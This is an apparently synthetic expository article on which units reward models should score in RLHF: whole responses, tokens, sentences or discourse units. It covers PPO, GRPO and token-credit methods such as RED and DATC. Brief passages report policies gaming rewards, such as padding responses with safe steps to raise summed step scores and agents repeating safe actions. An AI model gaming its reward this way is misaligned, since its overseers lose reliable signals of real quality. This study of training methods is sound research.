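# Which Units of Text Should Reward Models Score? Tokens, Sentences, Discourse Units and Whole Responses

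## What a reward model scores and what a discourse unit is

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a numerical score, which estimates how highly people (or an AI system standing in for them) would rate it. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

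A standard reward model gives one score to a whole response. It could instead score each sentence or each token, which is the word or word fragment a language model produces in a single step. It could also score the clause-sized units that linguists use to study discourse, the way a text is connected beyond the single sentence, together with the relations of cause, contrast or condition that join those units. A long response can be sound in most places and wrong in one, which is a reason to score small pieces. But a response can also mislead through the way its pieces connect, and this is harder to see when scoring small pieces.

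### Training from preferences, step by step

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set out the usual sequence. Developers sample several responses to the same prompt and show people two at a time. The people pick the better one. (They can also rate single responses or rank a longer list, but paired comparison is among the simplest and most common forms.)

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. It reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ as one sequence, and a linear layer turns its internal representation at the final position into a single number, $r(x,y)$. To fit that number to the human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another:

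$$\Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_a)}}{e^{r(x,y_a)} + e^{r(x,y_b)}} = \mathrm{Sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big)$$

The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choices people really made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \Pr(y_a \succ y_b \mid x)$$

Here $y_a$ is the preferred response in each pair and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model assigns the human choice a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Swapping the scores raises the loss to about 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The loss also has no term for position in the text. If a judge rejected a response because of one false claim in its third sentence,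 the data would show that the response was rejected but not why.

After this stage the reward model scores responses one at a time, and the policy update begins. The most common algorithm for it is proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO treats writing as a series of actions, each action being the choice of the next token given the prompt and the tokens so far. Every action needs a reward, and the reward model has supplied only one number, so the standard recipe puts it at the end. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, write this as

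$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the position of the last token.

A further network, the value model, predicts at each position how much reward is still to come. The difference between what happens and what the value model expected is the advantage of a token. In its simplest form it is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with $V(s_t)$ the prediction before the token, $V(s_{t+1})$ the prediction after it, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. Suppose the value model expects 0.6 before some word in the middle of a response and 0.2 after it. With no discount, that word gets an advantage of −0.4, although no judge ever looked at it by itself.

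PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability under the earlier policy that serves as the reference. The algorithm maximizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

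The clipping removes the incentive to push any token's probability far in one update. The second term penalizes the policy $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this training. The full set-up has four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

### Credit assignment, and three senses of "unit"

When a response of hundreds of tokens receives a single score, working out which tokens earned or lost the reward is called the credit assignment problem. The crudest approach is to treat all the tokens alike, as the older algorithm REINFORCE does. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that this makes the updates noisy, because each token receives the same return whatever it contributed. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many developers now use to train reasoning models,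 compares several responses to the same prompt but also gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO uses a value model to produce token-level advantages, which are only as good as that model's predictions.

Longer outputs make the problem worse. According to estimates collected in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), responses in early RLHF were about 500 tokens long, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more, often with a single success-or-failure signal at the end.

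Zhang also defines "credit" more strictly than everyday use does. A unit's credit is the expected difference in final reward between keeping the unit and replacing it with a reference alternative, starting from the state just before it and continuing under the same conditions. Credit thus depends on the alternative. The word "so" might deserve blame if the alternative was "and", but none if it was "therefore". When a reward model assigns a number to each token or clause, it is predicting this quantity rather than measuring it, and the prediction may or may not be accurate.

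Discussions of "sentence-level" or "token-level" reward often run together three separate things:

- The annotated unit is the stretch of text that judges label.
- The scored unit is the stretch to which the reward model gives a number.
- The updated unit is the stretch that the training algorithm treats as one action.

Wu and colleagues used different units for annotation, scoring and policy updates. For a question-answering task, they asked workers to mark errors in model outputs by highlighting the faulty span of text. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where a span began and ended, so the researchers did not train their reward models on spans. One model scored sub-sentences (stretches between commas or semicolons) for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored sentences for factual errors, and a third scored the whole answer for missing information. They assigned each score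 to the final token of its segment (any contiguous stretch of text treated as one unit). PPO then updated the policy token by token, as it always does.

In a second task, making text less toxic, the scores came from the toxicity detector Perspective, and nobody annotated the policy's outputs. Perspective had been trained on human-labelled text from online platforms.

| Training set-up | Annotated unit | Scored unit | Updated unit |
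|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training with PPO | Pair of whole responses | Whole response | Token |
| Wu and colleagues, relevance and coherence | Free span | Sub-sentence | Token |
| Same study, factual errors | Free span | Sentence | Token |
| Same study, missing information | Whole response | Whole response | Token |
| Same study, toxicity | Text from online platforms | Sentence | Token |

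The two tasks support different conclusions. In the toxicity task, the reward for a sentence was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. Over a whole response, these rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the full text, because the middle terms cancel. The whole-response reward was also a constant minus that toxicity. This makes the comparison a fairly clean test of the scored unit, since, leaving discounting aside, both versions of training gave the same total reward but at different points in the response.

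The question-answering comparison is less controlled. The baseline reward model learned from pairwise preferences over four outputs per prompt, whereas the fine-grained models learned from error spans marked in one output per prompt, with a separate model for each kind of error. The annotated unit, the scored unit and the number of reward models all differed, so the comparison can't show that smaller scored units alone caused a better result.

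### Elementary discourse units and the relations between them

Splitting sentences at commas is convenient for programmers, but linguists have spent decades on a more principled way to divide text. Much of that work derives from Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen began in about 1983 at the Information Sciences Institute in California. According to the RST site's *Intro to RST*, they were building programs that write text and could find no theory of discourse detailed enough to guide the programming.

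The smallest unit in an RST analysis is the elementary discourse unit, or EDU, which is roughly a clause, though defining it exactly takes many rules. Carlson and Marcu, in *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual*, wrote the rules for a corpus of 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles, and they admit that the line between syntax and discourse is blurry. In one of their examples, Xerox's profits grew and the growth drew mixed reviews from analysts. A writer can put this in two sentences, in one sentence with a relative clause ("which earned mixed reviews"), or in a single clause whose subject is "the growth". The meaning hardly changes, but under their rules the first two versions have two EDUs and the last has one.

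Several of the rules apply to short factual statements. Coordinated clauses become separate EDUs. A clause that completes the meaning of a verb stays in the same EDU as that verb, unless the verb reports speech or thought, as in "analysts estimated that sales declined". Time phrases such as "on Monday" are never separate EDUs, even when they describe something like an event. Carlson and Marcu chose these rules so that annotators would place boundaries consistently across many texts, and accepted that some information relevant to discourse would be lost.

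Discourse relations join the units. In most relations, one unit matters more to the writer's purpose. RST calls this unit the nucleus and the more dependent one the satellite. In the Evidence relation, for example, the nucleus is a claim and the satellite is its support. In some relations, such as Contrast and Sequence, no unit matters more than the others, and RST calls these relations multinuclear.

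Each relation has a definition that an analyst checks against the text. For Condition, the satellite must present a situation that has not happened, the situation in the nucleus must depend on it, and the writer must intend the reader to recognize that dependence. A text can meet this definition without the word "if".

Related units form larger spans, which are related to each other in turn, until a single tree covers the whole text. The leaves of the tree are EDUs, and each node above them stands for a relation between its children (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*). The distinction between nucleus and satellite ranks the parts of the tree by importance. Early work on automatic summarization used this ranking to delete satellites and keep the rest (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024, *eRST*).

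For reward models, the most important idea in RST is that the relations between parts of a text convey meaning themselves. The RST site analyses an abstract whose title describes Charles Darwin as a geologist and whose text reports that his work contributed significantly to geology. Readers understand the contribution as evidence for the title's description, although no clause says so. Denying that connection would make the text incoherent, though not self-contradictory. In *A Problem for RST*, Moore and Pollack similarly summarize the theory as holding that what a discourse conveys beyond its component clauses can be derived from its relations, but they argue that one level of analysis is not enough.

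Two rival frameworks drop parts of RST's structure. Annotators for the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) look for connectives such as "because" or "then" and label the relation between the two spans of text that each one links, called Arg1 and Arg2. Where adjacent sentences have no connective, annotators supply one that fits and mark the relation as implicit. They do not join these pairs into a tree or any other overall structure, which makes the work easier but leaves the larger organization of the text unrecorded. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) covers whole documents with a graph in which the same two units can have several relations at once. In "John bought an apartment. But he rented it", an SDRT analysis has both a narrative link and a contrast, while classical RST would make the analyst choose one. SDRT also has no nucleus and satellite. It separates relations that subordinate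 one unit to another from relations that coordinate them, but Zeldes and colleagues do not consider this equivalent to RST's ranking of units by importance.

Implicit relations are common, especially between sentences. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, reports 15,544 implicit relations between sentences in their newspaper corpus and 7,330 with an explicit connective. Within sentences, it reports 6,188 implicit relations and 16,905 explicit ones. A writer who splits a sentence in two will therefore often leave the reader to infer how the two parts are related.

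### Mara's rash

An invented example illustrates all these divisions. Mara has been taking tablets and has a rash. The rash started fading on Monday, she stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday, and the rash was gone by Friday. We assume that stopping the tablets had no effect on the rash, which was clearing up anyway. An assistant reports the episode in one of two ways.

Version A: "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday, so her rash was gone by Friday."

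Version B: "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday. Her rash was gone by Friday."

| Division | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one | 16, including "so" | 15 |
| Sentences | 1 | 2 |
| EDUs | [Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday,] [so her rash was gone by Friday.] | [Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday.] [Her rash was gone by Friday.] |
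| Relation | Cause, signalled by "so" | Cause or mere succession in time, with no signal |

The EDU boundaries follow from Carlson and Marcu's rules. "Taking the tablets" completes the verb "stopped", so it stays in the same EDU. The two time phrases stay with their clauses. The break before "so" separates two clauses that each have a subject and a verb.

A token such as "Wednesday" is neither true nor false by itself. Both EDUs are true in both versions, if "so" is treated as a link to the preceding clause and not as part of what the second clause states. Version A's single sentence contains the false causal claim, so a model that scores sentences at least has the error inside one unit. Version B only suggests that claim by placing two true sentences next to each other, so a model that scores each sentence separately has no false statement to penalize.

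Version B still suggests that the tablets caused the rash. Zeldes and colleagues cite a standard example from the SDRT literature, "Max fell. John pushed him." Readers infer that the push caused the fall, even though there is no connective and the events appear in reverse order. Version B presents the events in order, which makes the inference even easier. A reader who takes the same medicine and notices a rash may blame the tablets and stop a treatment they need.

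The frameworks label the link differently. In the PDTB scheme, version A has an explicit Contingency.Cause.Result relation, in which Arg1 gives the reason and Arg2 the effect. For version B, an annotator would have to supply the missing connective. "So" yields the same causal label, while "then" yields Temporal.Asynchronous.Precedence, which means only that one event came before the other. Under the RST site's *Relation Definitions*, the causal reading has two possible labels. If the writer's main concern is Mara's recovery, the rash clause is the nucleus and the relation is Non-volitional Cause. If the main concern is her decision to stop, the first clause is the nucleus and the relation is Non-volitional Result. The temporal reading of version B would be Sequence, with two nuclei. An SDRT graph could include both a causal and a temporal link.

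We can't tell from any of these labels whether the tablets caused the rash. Every RST definition implicitly means only that the analyst finds it plausible that the author found it plausible that the stated conditions hold. An annotator can therefore correctly label version A as causal even though the tablets didn't cause the rash. To catch the error, a reward model would have to identify the causal reading and then check it against the fact that the rash had been fading since Monday, which neither version mentions.

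## The case for scoring the whole response, and for spreading that score over tokens

Judges compare two answers by reading both and picking one, so a single score for the whole response matches what they do. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from this fact even though their own method works on tokens. Deciding whether a response is useful or follows its instructions often requires the full context. For example, a sentence that looks redundant may be the summary the user asked for, and a correct calculation may answer the wrong question.

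A whole-response score can also reflect any interaction between the parts. Suppose an assistant tells Mara either to keep taking her tablets or to stop, and gives as its reason either that the rash is unrelated or that it is an allergic reaction. A judge who doesn't know the diagnosis gives 1 to the two consistent answers (keep, unrelated; stop, allergic) and 0 to the two inconsistent ones. An additive score, which sums one score for the advice and one for the reason, can't reproduce these judgements. Each pair of answers contains each of the four pieces once, so an additive score must give both pairs the same total, but the judge's totals are 2 and 0. A function of the full text can reproduce the judgements, although a reward model will learn the interaction only if the judges noticed it and their preferences show it.

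Whole responses need no segmentation, so annotators don't have to agree on boundaries. The crowdworkers who highlighted errors for Wu, Hu and colleagues seldom agreed on where a faulty span began. For many tasks, only the finished response can be checked, as when a program is run against its tests.

Separate scores also let a policy accumulate reward by writing more. According to Zhang's survey, the developers of PURE, a method for scoring reasoning steps, argue that adding up step scores encourages a model to write safe steps that raise the total without making the answer more correct. A single final score does not reward such padding unless the reward model favours long responses.

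### A weak signal for a long response

The main objection is that one number says little about hundreds or thousands of tokens. GRPO with an automatic checker shows the problem clearly. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the checker gives each one a reward $R_g$ of 1 or 0. As *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) sets out, the advantage of response $g$ is

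$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight responses are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of about 1.73, including the tokens of any wrong turn that the model later corrected. Every token in the other six gets about −0.58, including the sound steps before the mistake. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

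This is mostly a problem of noise. A helpful token turns up more often in successful responses, so over enough samples its updates add up in the right direction. But the update for one response sums a term for every token, all multiplied by the same advantage, and the variance of that sum tends to grow with the response's length, though it is less clear how fast. One passage in Zhang's survey estimates that the signal per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task. A later passage, which is safer to rely on, rejects any universal multiplier of this kind because the variance also depends on how the terms correlate, on the baseline and on the distribution of trajectories.

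Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used PPO to train the small language model GPT-2 to write positive film reviews in fixed length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. When the reward came only at the end, training grew less stable as the reviews got longer, and runs often lost a good policy after finding it. Dividing the same total reward evenly among the tokens kept training stable at every length.

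Dividing the reward evenly adds no information about which tokens mattered, so the stability came only from when the reward arrived. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for settings that might have made the standard runs stable. PPO benefits because its value model no longer has to predict one distant reward. GRPO has no value model and already gives every token the same credit, so an even split doesn't help it. A token-level method can help GRPO only by assigning credit to the right tokens.

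### RED: crediting each token with the change in score

Most token-level reward for language models comes from spreading a whole-response score over the tokens. Annotators still judge the whole response and training still updates the model on each token, so only the placement of the reward changes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, do this with an ordinary reward model and no further training. Such a model normally computes a score only at the final position. RED applies the model's scoring layer at every position, which yields a score for each prefix, meaning the prompt and the response up to that point. A token's reward is the change in score when that token arrives:

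$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

As with the toxicity rewards of Wu, Hu and colleagues, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, which leaves

$$\sum_t \tilde{r}_t = R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing)$$

Here $R(x,\varnothing)$ is the model's score for the prompt with no response. It is the same for every response to that prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is best.

Suppose a user asks whether the tablets caused Mara's rash, and the policy answers "Probably not the tablets." The answer is five tokens, counting the full stop. The scores below are invented, and the prompt alone scores 0.2.

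| Token | Score of the text so far | RED reward | Standard reward | RED reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.7 | +0.8 | 0 | 1.1 |
| the | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| tablets | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| . | 1.0 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The five RED rewards add up to 0.8, the final score of 1.0 minus the starting score of 0.2. "Not" gets the largest reward, as one would hope. "Probably" gets a penalty because at that point the answer might still have blamed the tablets.

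In PPO, a token's advantage also includes later rewards, so that penalty does not act alone. Without discounting, the rewards from token $t$ to the end sum to $R(x,y) - R(x,y_{\le t-1})$, the final score minus the score just before the token. For "Probably" that is 0.8, the same as for the whole answer. RED therefore works much like a baseline. It subtracts what the reward model already predicted, which leaves the value model less to learn. This is also why Li and colleagues can prove that RED leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, the proof concerns the best possible policy, and practical training may stop well short of it.

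Li and colleagues trained three base models on question answering and on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's outputs with those of the model it started from, which had only learned to imitate example answers.

| Task and base model | PPO: wins / losses (%) | PPO with RED: wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
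| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 56.5 / 41.5 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.5 / 30.5 | 67.0 / 23.0 |

RED raised the average reward-model score in all six cases. In GPT-4's evaluations, the margin of wins over losses grew a lot in three cases and barely moved or shrank slightly in the other three. With LLaMA3 on questions, for instance, wins and losses each rose by about six points while ties fell. RED helps a policy score higher on its reward model, but it improves the answers themselves less consistently.

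A third task used separate models to score helpfulness and harm. In four of five set-ups, the share of safe responses rose or held steady under RED. In the fifth, which used the simpler algorithm RLOO, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

Li and colleagues also tested RED with random noise added to the token rewards. The noise was as large as the normal spread of rewards within a response, and they adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total fixed. Training with these noisy rewards still beat training with the standard end-of-response reward. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also suggests that much of RED's advantage under PPO doesn't depend on accurate credit for individual tokens.

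### Dividing the score by attention or by gradients

Chan and colleagues divide the score by attention instead. Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer that set how much each token contributes to the representation at another position. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights behind the reward model's final prediction, averages them across the last layer's parallel attention heads, and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. If token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$, its reward is

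$$\hat{r}_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,R(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the standard reward (zero until the last token) and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the score to spread. The total is always $R(x,y)$. The table gives the average reward during training for this method and the two alternatives.

| Task | Reward at the end only | Even division | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
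| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, dividing the reward evenly among tokens achieved about 86% of the gain, so attention added little. It added much more in the film reviews, where an even split did worse than no division. Li and colleagues found that ABC scored below plain PPO in both of the question-answering tests where they tried it. *SCAR* (2025), which instead divides reward by Shapley values from game theory, calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance. Attention weights also can't be negative, so if a response has a positive score, no token in it gets a negative reward, even in a false sentence.

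Gradients measure influence more directly, because they show how the score would respond to a small change in each token. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses them to compute how strongly each token in the response affects the probability of an AI judge's verdict, then divides the reward among the tokens in proportion. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called P2T, which defines a token's influence as the change in reward when a meaningless token replaces it.

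Hu and colleagues' method, DATC, also takes the policy into account. A token may affect the reward model's score, but training can only change the token's probability relative to the alternatives, so DATC estimates the effect of that change. It works within GRPO, in four steps.

First, GRPO computes the response's advantage $A$ as usual.

Second, one backward pass through the frozen reward model gives a gradient $f_t$ at each position. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the token's embedding (the vector that represents it) would raise the score fastest. Comparing it with the embedding $W_b$ of any token $b$ in the vocabulary gives a rough estimate of how $b$ would have scored in that place. DATC subtracts the average over the policy's own choices, where $p_t(c)$ is the probability of token $c$:

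$$C_t(b) = \langle f_t, W_b \rangle - \sum_c p_t(c)\,\langle f_t, W_c \rangle$$

Third, it estimates whether making the sampled token $a_t$ more probable would raise the reward, allowing for the probability that this takes from other tokens:

$$d_t = \frac{p_t(a_t)\,C_t(a_t) - S_t}{\sigma}, \qquad S_t = \sum_b C_t(b)\,p_t(b)^2$$

The term $S_t$ accounts for the shift in all the probabilities when one of them rises. The divisor $\sigma$ is the scale GRPO uses for the advantage.

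Fourth, it turns these values into weights that average 1 over the $T$ tokens, and multiplies the advantage by them:

$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t\big(A\,d_t/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights can become. Take a three-token response with $d$ values of 1, 0 and −1, and $\tau = 1$. If $A = 1$, the weights are about 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27, so the first token gets the most reinforcement. If $A = -1$, the order reverses and the last token gets the most suppression.

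Hu and colleagues trained two model families, each from two starting points. AlpacaEval, one of their benchmarks, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers.

| Starting model | GRPO, AlpacaEval win rate (%) | DATC, AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 |
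| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 |

The gain for the instruction-tuned Qwen model is smaller than the variation between DATC's three runs, while the other three gains are larger than that variation. The method added 6% to 9% to total GPU time.

The most informative test kept DATC's weights but shuffled them among the positions in each response. The AlpacaEval win rate on the Qwen base model fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. The location of the credit therefore mattered a great deal in this setting, whereas RED beat its baseline even with noisy credit. A plausible reason is that RED used PPO, which can benefit merely from receiving rewards earlier in the response, while DATC used GRPO, which can't.

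Among the rival methods in the same comparison, P2T scored 36.4%, about the same as GRPO, and RED scored only 13.2%. This doesn't overturn the earlier gains, because RED ran without the value model it had in the PPO experiments and its competitors' developers ran the test. But it does show that RED's token rewards don't improve results in every setting.

DATC's weights are always positive, and in the experiments they stayed between 0.25 and 4. A false clause in a good response is therefore reinforced less, though still with at least a quarter of the normal strength, and is never suppressed. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only a small step in a simplified model where each position can change independently, whereas a real policy uses the same parameters at every position.

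### What a token's score can mean

Many tokens are fragments of words. A tokenizer might split "unrelated" into "un" and "related", and no judge could say whether "un" was a good choice. This rules tokens out as annotated units for most purposes. It matters less when a program computes the credit, because the policy chooses tokens and any training signal must eventually reach them. However, ABC requires the policy and the reward model to share a tokenizer, and DATC requires their tokenizers to be aligned, so developers can't choose a reward model on quality alone.

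A deeper difficulty is that a token's value depends on what follows. RED gives "Probably" the same −0.3 whether the answer continues with "not the tablets" or "the tablets", because it fixes the reward before the next token exists. Similarly, in one of DATC's own examples, "The Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece", the word "accurately" got a very high weight, but it is worth reinforcing only because a correct term follows it.

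Prefix scores may also be arbitrary if the reward model was trained only on full responses, as *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves. The training loss includes no partial responses, so two models can give the same score to every complete response and different scores to every prefix. Real reward models may well do better, since they start from language models that already represent unfinished text, but standard preference training does not check whether they do.

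The meaning of a prefix score depends on how it is trained. *A Critical Look* proposes labelling every prefix of a preferred response as preferred, which penalises a good opening if the response later goes wrong. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible completion, so "Probably" loses no score, because "not the tablets" can still follow. PPO's value model instead scores a prefix by what the current policy is likely to write next, so "Probably" would get a low score if the policy usually continues by blaming the tablets.

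Finally, redistribution adds no human judgement. If judges preferred version A of Mara's story because it read more smoothly, the reward model would learn to score it higher, and a method that divides up the score might then reward "so", the word that states the false cause. A map of token scores can look like detailed feedback even though the only human input was a choice between two whole responses. *T-REG* (2025) adds some information by having the language model generate its own token rewards from opposing prompts, and reports gains of up to 3.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Those token rewards still involve no human judgement of individual tokens.

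### What reasoning and agent training uses

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training for reasoning still usually gives every token the same outcome reward, and proposes collecting more outcomes. The model finds the step where a failed attempt went wrong, returns to it, and writes several new continuations from there. Differences in their rewards reflect choices made after that point. This method outperformed standard GRPO across several models and benchmarks. It also provides evidence that spreading an existing score over tokens can't, but it requires generating more text.

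Agent training, in which a model uses tools over many turns, also tends to start from GRPO. Of the 31 agent methods that Zhang classes as core credit-assignment methods, 24 have GRPO as their baseline. Episode-level reward can fail badly here. Agents trained with the RAGEN framework, for example, fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

Zhang's survey covers 56 core methods from January 2024 to July 2026. Counting the labels in its inventory shows where the methods cluster. A step is a stage of reasoning, such as a line of a derivation, and a turn is one complete model output in an exchange with a user or a tool.

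| Unit that receives credit | Reasoning methods | Agent methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 7 | 0 |
| Segments or spans only | 3 | 0 |
| Steps or turns only | 7 | 23 |
| Mixed or other | 4 | 8 |

The remaining four methods divide credit among several cooperating agents. Some of Zhang's labels are wrong. Zhang lists RED as tested on mathematics, but Li and colleagues did not test it there and name mathematics as a weakness of their method. Zhang also describes RED as training a probe, which it doesn't. But the pattern is too strong to depend on a few entries.

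Turns suit agents because the training system can observe the result of a tool call. The popularity of turns is weaker evidence that they train better models. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in full, only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of the new method and its comparison, and only 10 repeated the training to measure uncertainty. None of the 56 methods assigns credit to elementary discourse units or to the relations between them.

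## The case for sentences and learned segments

Researchers who favour units between the token and the whole response want a unit large enough to carry meaning but small enough to show where a fault is. A judge can label a single sentence false or irrelevant, and scoring a ten-sentence response by sentence lets the training algorithm assign reward at ten points instead of one.

Sentences are the obvious candidates, but a language model can also place the boundaries, or annotators can mark whatever stretch of text they like.

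### Matching the unit to the kind of error

In 2023, Wu and colleagues chose their units by checking what annotators could agree on. Two workers marked errors in each of 300 answers. They agreed on whether the text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent for 83% of sub-sentences, on whether it had factual errors for 92% of sentences, and on whether information was missing for 85% of answers. These are raw percentages, so they include some agreement due to chance, especially where errors are rare.

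The relevance and factuality models gave each segment +1 if they predicted no error and −1 if they predicted one. The completeness model gave the whole answer one score. In training, the relevance, factuality and completeness rewards had weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Leaving aside completeness and the drift penalty, a false sentence made up of two relevant sub-sentences earns 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the policy still gains slightly by writing it. A true sentence with the same structure earns 1.1.

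In the toxicity task, GPT-2 wrote continuations of up to 48 tokens. The researchers took the toxicity score of the most toxic of four samples for each prompt, then averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a whole-response reward, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The sentence-trained model's text was also more fluent by an automatic measure. However, the researchers tuned the two versions separately, and the whole-response version ended up with a drift penalty three times as strong, so reward placement was not quite the only difference.

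The question-answering results are less decisive. Annotators preferred the overall quality of the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The fine-grained model therefore had 61 wins and 49 losses on a sample of 200 questions, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its gain in completeness was clearer, with 19.5% wins and 9.5% losses.

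One of the study's strongest results supports using separate criteria more than it supports scoring small units. The completeness model and the overall preference model both score whole answers, but the completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model. A narrow criterion seems easier to learn than a broad one, whatever the size of the unit.

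Error labels also took no longer to collect than preferences, since each took about six minutes per question. But error labels require a list of error types for every new task, and the rewards need balancing against one another. Removing the relevance model made answers about three quarters longer, as the policy copied long passages from its sources.

### Scoring the change at each sentence end

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, train a sentence-level model from ordinary preferences between whole responses. A separate neural network first splits each response into sentences $c_1, \ldots, c_n$. The reward model then scores the text at the end of each sentence, and the sentence's reward is the change since the previous one:

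$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \ldots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

RED applies the same subtraction to a finished reward model. Qiu and colleagues instead make it part of training. They build the response score out of the sentence rewards and fit that to the human choices:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\hat r(c_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j)}$$

Here $q$ is a vector computed from the full response, and $k_i$ is one computed from the text up to the end of sentence $i$. The model learns to produce both. The idea is to give a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is close in meaning to the finished response.

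The weights have to differ. If they all equalled $w$, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave $w\,[r(x,y) - r(x)]$, which is a whole-response score. With unequal weights, the intermediate scores stay in the sum, so the preference data help to train them. This partly fixes the arbitrary prefix scores of an ordinary reward model.

Suppose Mara asks about her rash and the prompt alone scores 0.2. The numbers are invented.

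| Sentence | Score of the text so far | Change | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tablets probably didn't cause your rash. | 0.8 | +0.6 | 0.2 | +0.12 |
| Stop taking them anyway. | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 |
| See a doctor if the rash comes back. | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.5 | +0.30 |

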